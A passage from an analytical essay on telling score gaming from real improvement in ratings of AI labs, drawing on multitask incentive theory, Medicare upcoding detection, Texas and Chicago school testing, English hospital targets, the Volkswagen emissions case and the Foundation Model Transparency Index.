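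Someone who designs a lab rating needs to know whether pushing labs to raise each indicator would make them safer, and what the easiest way to raise it is. Designers can't learn either from a correlation across nine labs, so they mostly borrow causal knowledge from elsewhere. For instance, using Stelling and colleagues' criteria makes sense if the practices that made aviation and nuclear power safer also work in AI labs. Nobody has tested that by, for example, getting randomly chosen labs to adopt a practice, and such an experiment would show little with so few labs.

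### Making real work the cheapest way to score

In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) assume that an evaluator already knows what each kind of effort does, and work out which scoring rules lead people to choose the right kind. In their main example, a teacher grades students on a test and on homework. An hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test score, an hour of copying answers adds 3 to the homework score, and an hour of studying adds 2 to each. If the teacher counts only one of the scores, students will cheat or copy to raise it. But if both count equally, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the average, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5. Studying remains the best choice as long as the test's weight is between one third and two thirds.

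If studying added only 1 point to each score, no weighting of the scores would get a student to study. The student could replace an hour of studying with twenty minutes of cheating and twenty minutes of copying, and get the same marks with twenty minutes to spare. A more complex formula wouldn't help either. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that if any rule that rewards higher scores can produce a given pattern of effort, a weighted sum can too.

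This suggests choosing indicators that a single real improvement would raise together, but that a lab would have to fake one at a time. A working whistleblower line could raise a lab's marks for its written policy, its staff survey and the reports it has resolved. To earn the same marks, a lab without one would have to write the policy, pressure its staff and invent the cases. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) addresses the related question of which criteria to score when people will take the easiest route to a pass. The aim there is to pass as many good candidates and as few bad ones as possible.

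Raters could instead hide the rule, but Kleinberg and Raghavan doubt that this works for long, because people learn the rule by watching the decisions. Partial secrecy can also misdirect effort. In the model in *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues, 2025), people who are unsure how a rule works favour whatever they expect to count for a lot and are most certain about. Since the AI Safety Index has no fixed weights, a lab might well put its effort into items it knows the reviewers will look at, such as published documents, whether or not these do the most for safety.

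### Effort taken from unscored work

Raising an indicator that does cause safety can still make a lab less safe if it takes effort away from something more important. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) is the standard account of this problem in economics. One of its examples is paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. The students' basic skills would then really improve, without anyone cheating.

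Suppose a lab has ten units of effort to divide between two safety tasks. Raters score one of them, perhaps its published risk assessments, and can't see the other, perhaps the security of its model weights. Each task has diminishing returns. With *s* units on the scored task, let

score = 2√s

total safety = 2√s + 3√(10 − s)

The score is completely honest, since it equals the amount of safety that the scored task produces.

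| Units on scored task | Units on unscored task | Score | Safety from unscored task | Total safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 11.0 |
| 3 | 7 | 3.5 | 7.9 | 11.4 |
| 6 | 4 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 10.9 |
| 9 | 1 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 9.0 |

If the rating leads the lab to put three units into the scored task instead of one, its score and total safety both rise. If the lab puts in nine instead of one, its score triples but total safety falls from 11 to 9. Total safety drops below its starting level once the lab puts in more than about 5.7 units.

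An outsider who looked only at the scored task would call the move to nine units an improvement, because the task causes safety and the lab does more of it. The causal definition classifies the move correctly only if the outsider counts everything the lab changed, including the work it stopped doing. The move is then gaming if the lab wanted a higher score, and ineffective effort if it thought the scored task mattered more. Checking the score against an audit measure of the same task would not reveal the problem, because the gain on that task is real.

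Holmstrom and Milgrom worked out how strongly to reward the measured task when the other can't be measured. The best reward is proportional to

B₁ − B₂ · (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. The fraction, which comes from the worker's costs, is the amount of unmeasured effort that each extra unit of measured effort displaces. If the displaced work is worth more than the measured work, the best reward is zero or negative. When doing one task makes the other easier, the fraction is negative and the reward should be stronger. For example, a lab that logs its security incidents for a rating may find them easier to fix.

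Sometimes it is best to offer no reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that homeowners rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are common and disruptive. They explain that a bonus would lead the builder to skimp on things the homeowner can't easily measure, like attention to detail. They proved that a fixed fee beats any bonus when the unmeasured part is essential and the builder will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. By analogy, a safety rating could be worse than no rating. But it is doubtful that AI labs would do a reasonable amount of safety work without a reward, because that work competes with work on new models, which the market rewards heavily.

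Holmstrom and Milgrom propose two other remedies that would suit labs better. The first is to give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A lab could give the security of its model weights a separate team and budget that the people preparing for the rating can't touch. The second is to restrict competing activities, most of all where performance is hard to measure. A lab could hold back every model until the security team signs off, which would encourage security work without anyone having to score it.

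### Measuring how much someone games

*Who's Gaming the System?* (Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues, 2024) uses American health insurance to examine how far outsiders can estimate gaming from the data they already have. Private insurers that contract with Medicare, the public system for people aged 65 and over, report their customers' illnesses to the government, which pays them based on these reports. Reporting extra illnesses, known as upcoding, is illegal but costs taxpayers over $12 billion a year.

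In the model, an insurer whose customers have a true illness rate *d*\* picks the reported rate *d* that maximises

R(d) − λ · c(d − d\*)

R is the payout and c is the cost of misreporting, which grows faster the further the insurer's report is from the truth. The number λ measures how reluctant the insurer is to game, so the insurers that game the most have the lowest λ.

Suppose the payout equals the reported rate and the cost is λ times the square of the exaggeration. Insurer A has healthy customers, with a true rate of 5%, and a λ of 10, so it reports 10%. Insurer B has sicker customers, with a true rate of 12%, and a λ of 30, so it reports about 14%. A has doubled its rate and B has added only about 2 percentage points, but B looks worse to an outsider who sees only the reported rates.

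Chang and colleagues proved that the reported rate sets a minimum for λ, the value λ would have if every reported illness were false. It sets no maximum, because every reported illness might be true. Statisticians call such a quantity *partially identifiable*, meaning that the data rule out some values but no amount of data can pin down the exact one. In the example the minimum is 5 for A and 3.66 for B, so anyone ranking insurers by this minimum would accuse the wrong one. Score inflation at a lab has the same problem. If a lab's grade rises by a point, anywhere from none to all of the rise could be inflation, based on the grade alone. Only information about the true values narrows the range. If auditors established that A's true rate was between 4% and 6%, outsiders would know that A had added 4 to 6 percentage points.

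A ranking is easier to recover. If insurers A and B had the same customers, the one that reported more illness would be the more willing to game. Their customers differ, but statisticians can compare those who are alike in age, medical history and so on to estimate what B would have reported for A's customers. In simulations with twenty insurers whose customers differed a lot, auditing the top seven on such a ranking caught 86% of the five worst offenders on average, compared with 52% for a standard anomaly detector. The advantage disappeared when the insurers had similar customers.

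The real-data test was much weaker. Since insurers' records are not widely available, Chang and colleagues treated each US state as a single agent and compared diabetes diagnoses among 37,893 Medicare patients. Nobody knows which states upcode more, so they checked their ranking against 104 statistics about the states' health care. Four of the five strongest positive correlations involved for-profit providers, which fits a common suspicion about who upcodes. But the strongest correlation was only 0.29 (p = 0.036), and the other four weren't significant at the usual 5% level. With 104 statistics, about five would be expected to reach that level by chance alone. The test shows that the method can run on real data, but it gives little evidence that the method finds gaming.

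### Fewer than ten labs

The ranking depends on several assumptions, most of which would not hold for AI labs. Chang and colleagues assume that everyone faces the same rewards and penalties for misreporting. A good safety grade is probably worth more to Anthropic, which recruits partly on its reputation for responsible practices, than to a company that mainly sells cheap open models. If Anthropic's indicators rose faster, the cause might be a bigger reward rather than a greater willingness to game.

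The method also requires overlap, meaning that any kind of customer could have ended up with any insurer. Insurers have thousands of customers, so many of one insurer's customers closely resemble another's. Labs often have no such match, because each has one governance structure and a few leading models that no other lab shares.

The worst problem is that Chang and colleagues attribute every remaining difference between agents to gaming. They acknowledge that this ignores differences in quality of care. For example, a provider may diagnose more diabetes because its doctors look harder for it. For labs, the equivalent of quality is safety, which is what outsiders are trying to measure. If two labs had the same observed characteristics and one scored higher because it was safer, the method would rank the safer lab as gaming more.

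Even if all the assumptions held, results from only nine labs would be unreliable. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, found an apparent trade-off across seven models, with a rank correlation of −0.64, but the correlation across 18 models was 0.02. About a quarter of random groups of seven models gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

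The method might still work for a narrower question. Suppose several labs each graded the same thousand transcripts of AI conversations for dangerous behaviour. A lab that consistently reported fewer problems than the rest would be grading more leniently, which could be a sign of gaming or of an honest disagreement about what counts as dangerous.

### Where intent comes in

The causal definition of gaming doesn't depend on motive. In Miller and colleagues' sense, a lab that sincerely sets up a reporting line nobody uses has gamed its rating as much as a lab that wrote its policy to impress the raters. Chang and colleagues describe λ as an agent's willingness to game, but they estimate it from reported diagnoses alone, so a clerk who misreads charts could have the same λ as one who invents illnesses.

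Leaving out intent helps when deciding how much credit a lab should get, because outsiders rarely have good evidence of intent and the risk to the public is the same either way. Intent does matter for blame; fraud, for example, generally requires that someone knew a statement was false. Miller and colleagues concede that people use "gaming" and "improvement" as moral judgements, usually from the point of view of whoever runs the system. Calling a lab's sincere failure gaming would therefore read as an accusation, so it is worth keeping *ineffective effort* as a separate term. Chang and colleagues also warn that people could use unfounded accusations of gaming as a weapon, and suggest running a detection system for a while without acting on its results.

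Gaming can also be defensible. Miller and colleagues cite work arguing that people may have a legitimate interest in controlling how a rule treats them, whether or not they improve. A lab that thinks an indicator is badly designed might raise it as cheaply as possible and spend the savings on safety work it considers more useful. When most competitors inflate their results, a safe lab may have to do the same to avoid looking less safe than they do, and its rating may become more accurate as a result. Gaming is therefore weak evidence that a lab is unsafe.

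### Learning from how labs respond

People's attempts to raise a score can also teach the evaluator which indicators affect the outcome. Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2021), in *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics*, imagine a university whose past data show that students tend to succeed if they had good school grades or if their parents drove them to the visit day in expensive cars. If the university starts rewarding expensive cars, families will rent them, the link between cars and success will weaken, and the university will learn to ignore cars. If it rewards grades, applicants will study more and do better at university, and the link will hold. Bechavod and colleagues proved that an evaluator who keeps updating a simple scoring rule eventually learns how much each feature affects the outcome, as long as the rule sometimes puts weight on features nobody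 has tried to change yet.

Yan and colleagues showed that an evaluator who deliberately changes the rule can recover a whole causal graph. With one family of cost functions, this takes one round per variable. The AI Safety Index has 37 indicators, so the process would take more than 37 years at one edition a year.

Besides time, the method requires outcomes that raters can observe. Bechavod and colleagues' evaluator sees how each student turns out. For AI labs, the outcome that matters most is whether they cause a catastrophe, which everyone hopes never to observe, so raters would have to use something more frequent, such as security breaches or dangerous flaws that outside testers find. The method also works only with real changes. Renting a car is a real change, even though it's useless, but cheating on an exam doesn't change what the student knows, so it can't show whether knowledge matters.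 Likewise, if labs respond to a rating by actually hiring investigators, raters can eventually find out whether investigators help. If labs only claim to have hired them, and dangerous flaws keep appearing, raters could wrongly conclude that investigators are useless.

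## How schools, hospitals and car tests told the two apart

People who rate AI labs rarely find out whether a higher score meant a safer lab. Researchers who study schools, hospitals and cars have sometimes been able to check their scores, because they had a second source of evidence about what the scores were meant to measure. Some of the gains they checked were largely inflated, and others were real.

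Most of this research comes from American schools. In the 1990s several states began to reward or punish schools, teachers and students according to results on state tests, and scores often rose fast. Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001), in *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions*, argued that the traditional ways of validating a test are inadequate for gains made under such pressure. A test that ranks students well when nobody prepares for it may still exaggerate their progress once teachers drill them in its format.

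### A second test with nothing riding on it

Students in Texas had to pass the state test to graduate, and the results affected teachers' and principals' evaluations and sometimes their pay. Scores rose so much that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared the rise with results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to samples of students across the country. NAEP is an audit measure because it gives no scores for individual students or schools, so a Texas school had nothing to gain by preparing for it.

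Klein and colleagues put the two tests on one scale by dividing each gain by the standard deviation of the scores. For comparison, small classes raised third-grade reading scores in Tennessee by about 0.25 on that scale. Between 1994 and 1998, white fourth graders in Texas gained 0.31 in reading on the state test but only 0.13 on NAEP. If NAEP covered everything that Texas meant by reading, the other 0.18, nearly 60% of the gain, was score inflation. This estimate is rough because Klein and colleagues did not compare the content of the two tests, and students may have learned things that only the state test covered. The discrepancy was larger for students of colour, who gained 0.15 on NAEP and up to 0.49 on the state test.

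A real gain may not have been caused by the test. Reading scores on NAEP rose about as much in the country as a whole, so Texas might have made its 0.13 gain without any rewards or penalties. But in fourth-grade maths, Texas students gained between 0.25 and 0.43 on NAEP, well ahead of the nation, although they gained even more on the state test. So even this famous case of inflation included some real progress beyond the national trend.

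Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the state test. State maths scores had a correlation of 0.46 with scores on another maths test among individual students, but only 0.02 among school averages. Averages normally agree better than individual scores because errors cancel out, and the school averages on the three other tests did agree, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.88. In these schools, the state test was still useful for distinguishing strong students from weak ones, but useless for comparing schools. One possible reason is that some schools coached much harder than others, which would raise their averages. Klein and colleagues warn against generalising from 20 schools in one region. Still, a lab's rating resembles a school average more than a student's score, since each lab decides how hard to prepare.

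Klein and colleagues could not establish why the tests gave different results. They suspected that schools were preparing students narrowly for the Texas exam, because the state published its questions after each exam, the next year's questions looked much the same, and some schools hired contractors to help students prepare.

Experts argued about Texas even though everyone respected the audit measure. A few months earlier, another team at the same research organisation, RAND, had praised the state's NAEP results. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* described the two papers as in direct conflict, but they conflict less than that suggests because they made different comparisons. The earlier team compared Texas with other states after adjusting for students' backgrounds, whereas Klein and colleagues compared Texas's results on the state test with its results on NAEP. Texas students may have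 done well for their circumstances while the state test exaggerated how fast they were improving.

### Retesting the same classrooms

When two tests disagree, the cause could be coaching, cheating or a difference in content. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for cheating by school staff in Chicago, where test results decided which schools went on probation and which children had to attend summer school. They estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4–5% of elementary classrooms a year, and found that its frequency changed sharply with quite small changes in incentives.

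Their method starts by predicting each student's answers from past scores and background. It then looks for four oddities in a class's answer sheets:

- a block of identical answers that chance is unlikely to produce
- answers that are too similar across the class as a whole
- answers that are very similar on a few questions but not on the rest
- students who get hard questions right and easy ones wrong

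Jacob and Levitt also looked for scores that jumped one year and sagged the next, since children don't keep knowledge they never had.

In 2002 the head of Chicago's public schools invited them to try the method on new results. Jacob and Levitt (2002), in *Catching Cheating Teachers*, report what happened. They sorted classrooms into groups and predicted which would lose their gains. Three to four weeks after the original exam, trained staff gave 117 classrooms a different version of it and guarded the answer sheets closely. These are the reading results, in units of which a typical student gains about 15 a year:

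| Classrooms | Original gain | Change on retest | Gain left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gain, suspicious answers | 28.8 | −16.2 | 12.6 |
| Ordinary gain, suspicious answers | 16.6 | −8.8 | 7.8 |
| Anonymous accusations | 26.2 | −6.8 | 19.4 |
| Large gain, no suspicious answers | 20.6 | +0.5 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (reading and maths combined) | 14.5 | −2.3 | 12.2 |

The result is convincing because reading scores held in the classrooms that had made large gains but weren't suspected of cheating. Students knew that the retest didn't count, so they might have tried less hard, and regressional Goodhart could also have lowered unusually high scores. Either effect should have lowered scores in those classrooms too. The school system went on to investigate 29 classrooms where scores had fallen by more than a year's progress.

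The same procedure also cleared teachers of suspicion. Chicago had previously focused its retests on the classrooms with the largest gains, which put its best teachers under the same suspicion as those who cheated. Jacob and Levitt identified 17 classrooms whose large gains were probably honest, and suggested that such teachers might deserve rewards.

The maths results were less clear. Classrooms with large gains and suspicious answers lost 10.7 units on the retest but kept a gain of 19.3, more than the district average of 16.9. Jacob and Levitt think this is because they had used large gains to select suspect classrooms, and so included some honest ones. The retest also corrected their assumptions about which answer patterns predicted a fall. Blocks of identical answers were a weak predictor, and the best was students getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

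However, retesting showed only that certain teachers hadn't altered the answers, not that their students had become better readers in general. The second exam was of the same type as the first, so a class that had spent months practising that type of question would keep its gain. Jacob's separate research in Chicago found that much of the city's improvement did not carry over to other tests.

### Lasting gains in Florida

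Florida has given its schools letter grades since 1999. An F brought public embarrassment and state supervision, and under the original rules a second F within four years entitled students to a voucher for a private school. The number of F schools dropped from 70 in 1999 to 4 in 2000 and none in 2001. According to *Feeling the Florida Heat?* (Rouse, Hannaway and colleagues, 2007), this was partly because schools had learned how the grades were calculated. A school got an F only if it failed in reading, writing and maths, so it could avoid one by improving in just one subject, and many people thought writing scores were the easiest to raise quickly.

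In 2002 Florida changed its formula for grading schools, and 60 schools got an F. Rouse and colleagues applied the old formula to the same year's scores and found that 30 of the 35 elementary schools with an F would have received a D or C. A rater who saw only the grades would have concluded that failing schools had disappeared and then returned.

Those schools' later results were more encouraging. The state announced the details of the formula in March 2002, when students were already taking the tests, so schools had almost no chance to control whether they landed above or below the cutoff for an F. Rouse and colleagues could therefore compare schools just below the cutoff with schools just above it, which should otherwise have been similar. A year later, fifth graders in F schools scored 0.07 to 0.14 standard deviations higher than expected from that comparison.

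Florida students also took a national test that didn't count towards the grades. F schools improved on that test too, but by less, which suggests that teachers taught to the graded test somewhat but that most of the gain was not specific to it. Students from F schools were still ahead in seventh grade, after they had moved to other schools. Rouse and colleagues found no sign in the same students' earlier scores that they had been pulling ahead before the grades came out.

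To learn how the gains came about, Rouse and colleagues surveyed the principals of Florida's regular public schools before and after the new grades, and more than 70% replied each time. F schools gave more time to instruction and reorganised the school day. They added about 80 minutes of planning and preparation time for teachers, while D schools cut nearly an hour. Such changes accounted for at least 15% of the reading gain and 38% of the maths gain. These shares are only suggestive, because principals described their own schools and nobody assigned the practices at random. F schools may also have given less time to subjects the state didn't test. They were more likely to relax their minimum hours for social studies and art, although that difference was not statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for other factors.

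Figlio and Rouse (2005), in *Do Accountability and Voucher Threats Improve Low-Performing Schools?*, had been more sceptical about Florida's first round of grades. Changes in which students attended the schools explained most of the relative gains in reading. In maths, gains on the lower-stakes test were mainly in the grade whose scores counted. The same grading system therefore produced doubtful gains in one period and fairly solid gains in another. Figlio and Rouse also found that low-graded schools seemed to respond more to the stigma than to the threat of vouchers. This is mildly encouraging for people who rate AI labs, because they can embarrass a lab but can't take away its customers.

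Florida's school grades may need another audit. WLRN's *Do Florida's record-high school grades mask concerns about student achievement?* (2026) reported that a record 76% of the state's public schools received an A or a B in 2025–26, while recent studies found students falling behind their national peers in reading and maths. The grades also count measures such as graduation rates, so both trends could be accurate, but parents who take an A to mean that students read well would be misled.

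### Hospital waits and the traces gaming would leave

Patients in England's National Health Service had long waited many months for routine operations. From 2001 the government enforced a maximum wait of 18 months, and lowered it in steps to six months by the end of 2005. It published hospitals' results, could fire the managers of poor performers, and gave successful hospitals more independence. Critics called this "targets and terror". Scotland, which had recently taken control of its own health service, did not adopt the policy.

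Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, used Scotland to estimate what would have happened in England without the policy. They subtracted the change in Scottish waits from the change in English ones, a method called difference-in-differences. By this measure, the policy cut the average wait by 13 days and took 55 days off the wait that only one patient in ten exceeded. Hospitals also admitted 11% more patients for non-emergency treatment, so they hadn't shortened the waits by treating fewer people.

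These waits came from patients' treatment records, which give the dates of the decision to admit and of the admission itself. The target applied to a different figure, the number of people on the official list who had waited too long. A hospital could improve that figure by temporarily suspending a patient from the list, but the patient wouldn't be admitted any sooner.

Propper and colleagues then listed ways a manager could meet the target in ways that harmed patients, and looked for evidence of each. Sending patients home early would shorten hospital stays, and neglecting emergencies might reduce emergency admissions. The policy had no detectable effect on either. If hospitals had put patients who had waited a long time ahead of sicker people, more patients should have arrived with complications, and there was no sign of that. Relative to Scotland, the share of patients who died within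 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points, and by 2.1 points for emergency heart attack patients. The comparison couldn't show whether urgent patients waited longer, because the speed at which the two countries admitted them had begun to diverge before the policy.

Hospitals in England didn't have to count "planned" admissions, such as a course of chemotherapy, and the share of these rose sharply. The rise doesn't appear to have been gaming, because it began before the targets and hospitals close to missing a target added no more planned cases than others did.

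Suspensions and removals from the list did rise with the pressure. When the share of patients about to exceed the limit rose by one percentage point, suspensions rose by about 2% and removals by nearly 3%. A hospital under heavy pressure admitted about 400 more patients a quarter than one under light pressure, but it also removed 180 more and suspended 70 more. Propper and colleagues conclude that this was either better list-keeping or too small to affect patients' health. That may be too generous because, as they acknowledge, their death rates cover only patients whom hospitals treated and so can't show harm to someone who was removed from the list and never treated.

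Wales provides a second comparison. *Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) points out that England and Wales had similar policies and resources before 2001, and that afterwards they differed mainly in what happened to hospitals that failed. Propper and colleagues report that this comparison also found that the English regime shortened waits.

England also required emergency departments to deal with every patient within four hours. To meet the limit, staff might admit people who didn't need a bed or discharge people who did, and either habit should show up in hospital records. Kelman and Friedman's *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction* examined all 155 English hospital trusts and found that waiting times improved dramatically between 2003 and 2006, with no evidence of any of the predicted side effects.

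Yet some organisations under the same regime did game their targets. In 2001 the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, reported that nine hospital trusts had improperly altered their waiting lists. Ambulance services had to reach most life-threatening calls within eight minutes, and some recorded a suspicious number of arrivals just inside the limit. Some hospitals kept emergency patients in ambulances outside, because the four-hour limit was measured only from when they came through the door.

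These findings are compatible. The auditors looked for misconduct at particular trusts, while Propper and colleagues and Kelman and Friedman measured what happened across the country. Nine trusts could falsify their lists without much affecting a national average. The opportunity to cheat also varied, since ambulance crews report their own arrival times, whereas patients know whether they have had their operations. So most of the fall in waits was real, though the official figures probably overstated it at some hospitals.

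Propper and colleagues suggest several reasons why the targets worked. Nearly everyone agreed that long waits were a problem, the government announced the limits years ahead so that hospitals could reorganise, and it provided extra money. Labs have plenty of money, but they and their raters agree much less about what needs fixing.

### Driving the car out of the laboratory

Cars sold in the United States must meet limits on emissions of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. For decades regulators checked this mainly in a laboratory, with the car on rollers following a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's diesels passed. In 2013 engineers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. The two Volkswagens emitted roughly 5 to 35 times the permitted amount. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so the road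 test wasn't too hard for a diesel to pass.

The measurements showed that the laboratory result was misleading, but not why. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and updated the cars' software. Regulators in California tested the updated cars, found that they still polluted far too much, and refused to approve the next year's models. In September 2015 the company admitted that its software detected the laboratory test from clues such as a steering wheel that didn't move, and ran the full emission controls only during the test. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

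Diesels from many other manufacturers were also much dirtier on European roads than in the laboratory. Some had emission controls that switched off in cool weather, which the makers said protected the engine. The instruments showed how inflated the laboratory scores were, but not whether gaming was the cause. The European Union began requiring on-road tests for new models in 2017, which made the dispute about motives less important.

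### Five designs, and what AI labs lack

| Design | Where it worked | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A measure without stakes | Texas, Florida | How much of a gain carries over to another measure of the same quality | Damage to things neither measure covers |
| A comparison group | England and Scotland; Florida schools on either side of the F line | Whether the pressure caused the gain | Other changes that affected only one group |
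| Retesting under guard | Chicago | Whether the result holds when nobody can tamper with it | Coaching for that type of test |
| A search for predicted side effects | English hospitals | Whether known ways of gaming left traces | Tricks that nobody thought of |
| Testing in normal use | Volkswagen | Whether behaviour in the test matches behaviour outside it | The reason for a difference |

There are too few AI labs for most of these methods. Florida had more than 1,600 graded elementary schools, and Chicago had nearly 7,000 classrooms, so researchers could set some aside as controls. The AI Safety Index covers nine companies, all of which can read the same criteria on the same day, so none can serve as a control as Scotland did for England's hospitals. The closest substitute may be to compare indicators within a lab. If a lab's scores jump on items that raters announced in advance but stay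 flat on similar items that they withheld, the lab has probably worked on the announced items rather than on safety.

Having few cases to compare matters less when each is measured often. Propper and colleagues' main comparison involved only two countries, but they had 24 quarters of records for each and could check the result against differences between individual hospitals. Raters grade labs once or twice a year, and they often change the questions. New questions make trends harder to read, though they can also expose narrow preparation, as Florida's new formula did and as the revised Foundation Model Transparency Index partly does. Chicago could retest the same children within a month, but labs keep replacing their models, so outsiders who want to repeat a safety test may find that the model has changed. A lab could solve this by keeping the exact version it tested and giving testers access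 to it.

The lack of an accepted measure of safety is harder to fix. Regulators can measure nitrogen oxides without the manufacturer's approval, a national panel of experts agreed on what NAEP should cover, and Medicare's auditors can check whether a patient has diabetes. Nobody has a comparable measure of how well a lab prevents a catastrophe, so a second safety rating may miss the same things as the first. When two ratings disagree, outsiders have no agreed reason to trust one over the other.

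Searching for predicted side effects and testing in normal use are the most practical designs for labs, because both work on narrow questions. Researchers have already tested chatbots without telling them they were being tested, and an auditor could test a lab's procedures the same way. In the invented lab with the whistleblower policy, the board might let an auditor send a realistic but fake report through the anonymous line to see whether an investigator answers within the promised ninety days. The auditor would have to make the report hard to recognise as a test, or the lab could answer that one promptly and ignore the rest.

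## What repeated scorecards show

Researchers have used two scorecards to rate AI companies several times, so outsiders can compare editions. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, published in 2023, 2024 and 2025, measures how much companies disclose. The AI Safety Index, whose fourth edition came out in July 2026, grades how well they manage risks. Some scores moved a great deal between editions. A score can move because the company changed what it does or because the raters changed their questions, evidence or standards.

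### A hundred yes-or-no questions

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover the resources behind a model, such as data and computing power; 30 cover the model itself, including its risks; and 36 cover what happens after release, such as monitoring and rules for users. A company earns a point by disclosing enough, regardless of what the disclosure shows. If it publishes a test showing that its safeguards barely work, it earns the same point as a company that publishes a test showing that its safeguards work well.

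Two members of the team score each company on each indicator separately, then discuss any disagreements. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions before discussion. Each company then sees its scores and can correct them or disclose more.

### Why the average rose and then fell

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. The questions were the same in the first two editions, so they can't explain the rise, but the source of the answers changed. In 2023 the team searched for public information itself, and in 2024 it scored reports that the companies wrote. Wan and colleagues report that companies used these reports to publish new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. If the target is transparency, that's a genuine improvement, though some of the points were easy to earn. Several companies earned them just by stating that they had used no human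 labour to create training data.

The team may also have missed some facts that were already public in 2023, since a search by hand overlooks a lot. In 2025 it tested an AI agent against its own researchers on six companies. The agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, though not all of it would have earned a point. The agent missed information that the researchers had found on an average of 8.

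In 2025 Wan and colleagues kept only 9 of the 100 indicators, derived 36 from old ones and wrote 55 new ones. They made some stricter because companies had been earning points for disclosures that the team didn't consider useful, such as describing a language model's capabilities as "text generation". A company now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model for. Other changes made points easier to get. For example, companies only have to name their five largest data sources of each kind. They can also get a point for admitting that they lack a figure, such as the energy used in training, if they name the supplier that has it.

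The way the team got its information changed too. Only seven companies sent reports, down from 14, and the team wrote reports on six others from public sources. The companies that wrote their own averaged 54 points, and the other six averaged 25. Part of that gap comes from the method, since a company can include facts that outsiders don't know. But the companies that sent no report also seem to be less open in general. On six indicators that anyone can check, such as whether a company has released its model's weights, they averaged 3.5 points, compared with 4.6 for the companies that sent reports.

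Wan and colleagues list these possible causes of the fall without estimating how much each contributed, but their figures allow a rough calculation. The table shows eight companies that they scored in both years. Wan and colleagues give two 2025 scores each for Anthropic and Meta, and the table uses the ones that match their overall average.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Author of the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|
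| IBM | 64 | 95 | IBM |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | Writer |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | Index team |
| Google | 47 | 41 | Google |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | Amazon |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | OpenAI |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | Meta |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | Index team |
| Average | 52.9 | 47.1 | |

These companies fell by about 6 points on average, compared with the headline fall of 17. A ninth, AI21 Labs, also fell slightly, to 66. So roughly two thirds of the headline fall came from scoring different companies. The four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5.

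Among the six companies in the table that wrote their own reports in both years, the average fell only from 52.8 to 52.2. The drop in the overall average is therefore poor evidence that companies in general became more secretive. The six-company average is little evidence that they stayed as open as before, because nobody knows what the six would have scored on the old questions, and their individual scores varied widely. IBM gained 31 points and Meta lost 29.

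### Information that companies stopped giving

Comparing what a company disclosed on the same subject in both years gives better evidence of secrecy. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024 (1.2 trillion tokens, or small pieces of text) but not in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplies its computing power. Meta named the type of chip it used but no longer said how many. OpenAI had once described in some detail how it enforces its usage rules with warnings, suspensions and bans, but in 2025 Wan and colleagues found little more than a remark that the model can refuse to use an image tool.

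Each edition covers a company's current flagship model, so in most of these cases the company said less about a new model rather than removing facts it had already published. Mistral's score fell 37 points partly because in 2024 the team rated a model that anyone could download, and in 2025 it rated one that Mistral keeps on its own servers.

Several companies also put their refusals in writing. Anthropic used the same sentence about protecting its competitive advantages for 27 indicators. Google acknowledged that it doesn't disclose information on 30 indicators, and sometimes gave a specific reason, such as the risk that details of its training data would help someone poison it. A written refusal is better evidence of secrecy than a blank, because the team can't have just overlooked the answer.

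### Points for talking to the raters

After the first round of scoring in 2025, discussions with companies raised scores by 9.71 points on average, and AI21 Labs gained 19. The average gain is nearly as large as the 11-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. A company may have gained points by disclosing something new, which makes it more transparent, or by pointing to a document that the team had missed, which makes its score more accurate. It may also have only reworded an answer to fit the criteria, which may do neither. Wan and colleagues don't separate these sources of the gain, so a company with a low score may be secretive or may just not have had time to discuss its score by email.

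IBM shows how hard it can be to tell whether a company is being open or is just good at answering the indicators. In 2025 the index's team gave companies an example of a satisfactory answer for each indicator, and almost every IBM disclosure follows the format of the examples. This probably helped IBM reach 95, the highest score in the index's history. But its answers also contain facts that most rivals withhold and that IBM couldn't have copied from the examples. For instance, IBM put the cost of its model at $10 million, with $4 million for processing data and $2 million for each of three stages of experiments and training.

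The figures could still be wrong, and outsiders would struggle to notice because they can't easily estimate such costs. Some companies also have less to lose from openness, since a $10 million model has fewer secrets worth protecting. Wan and colleagues note that the developers whose models probably use the most computing power are the least open about how much they use.

### What nine indicators can carry

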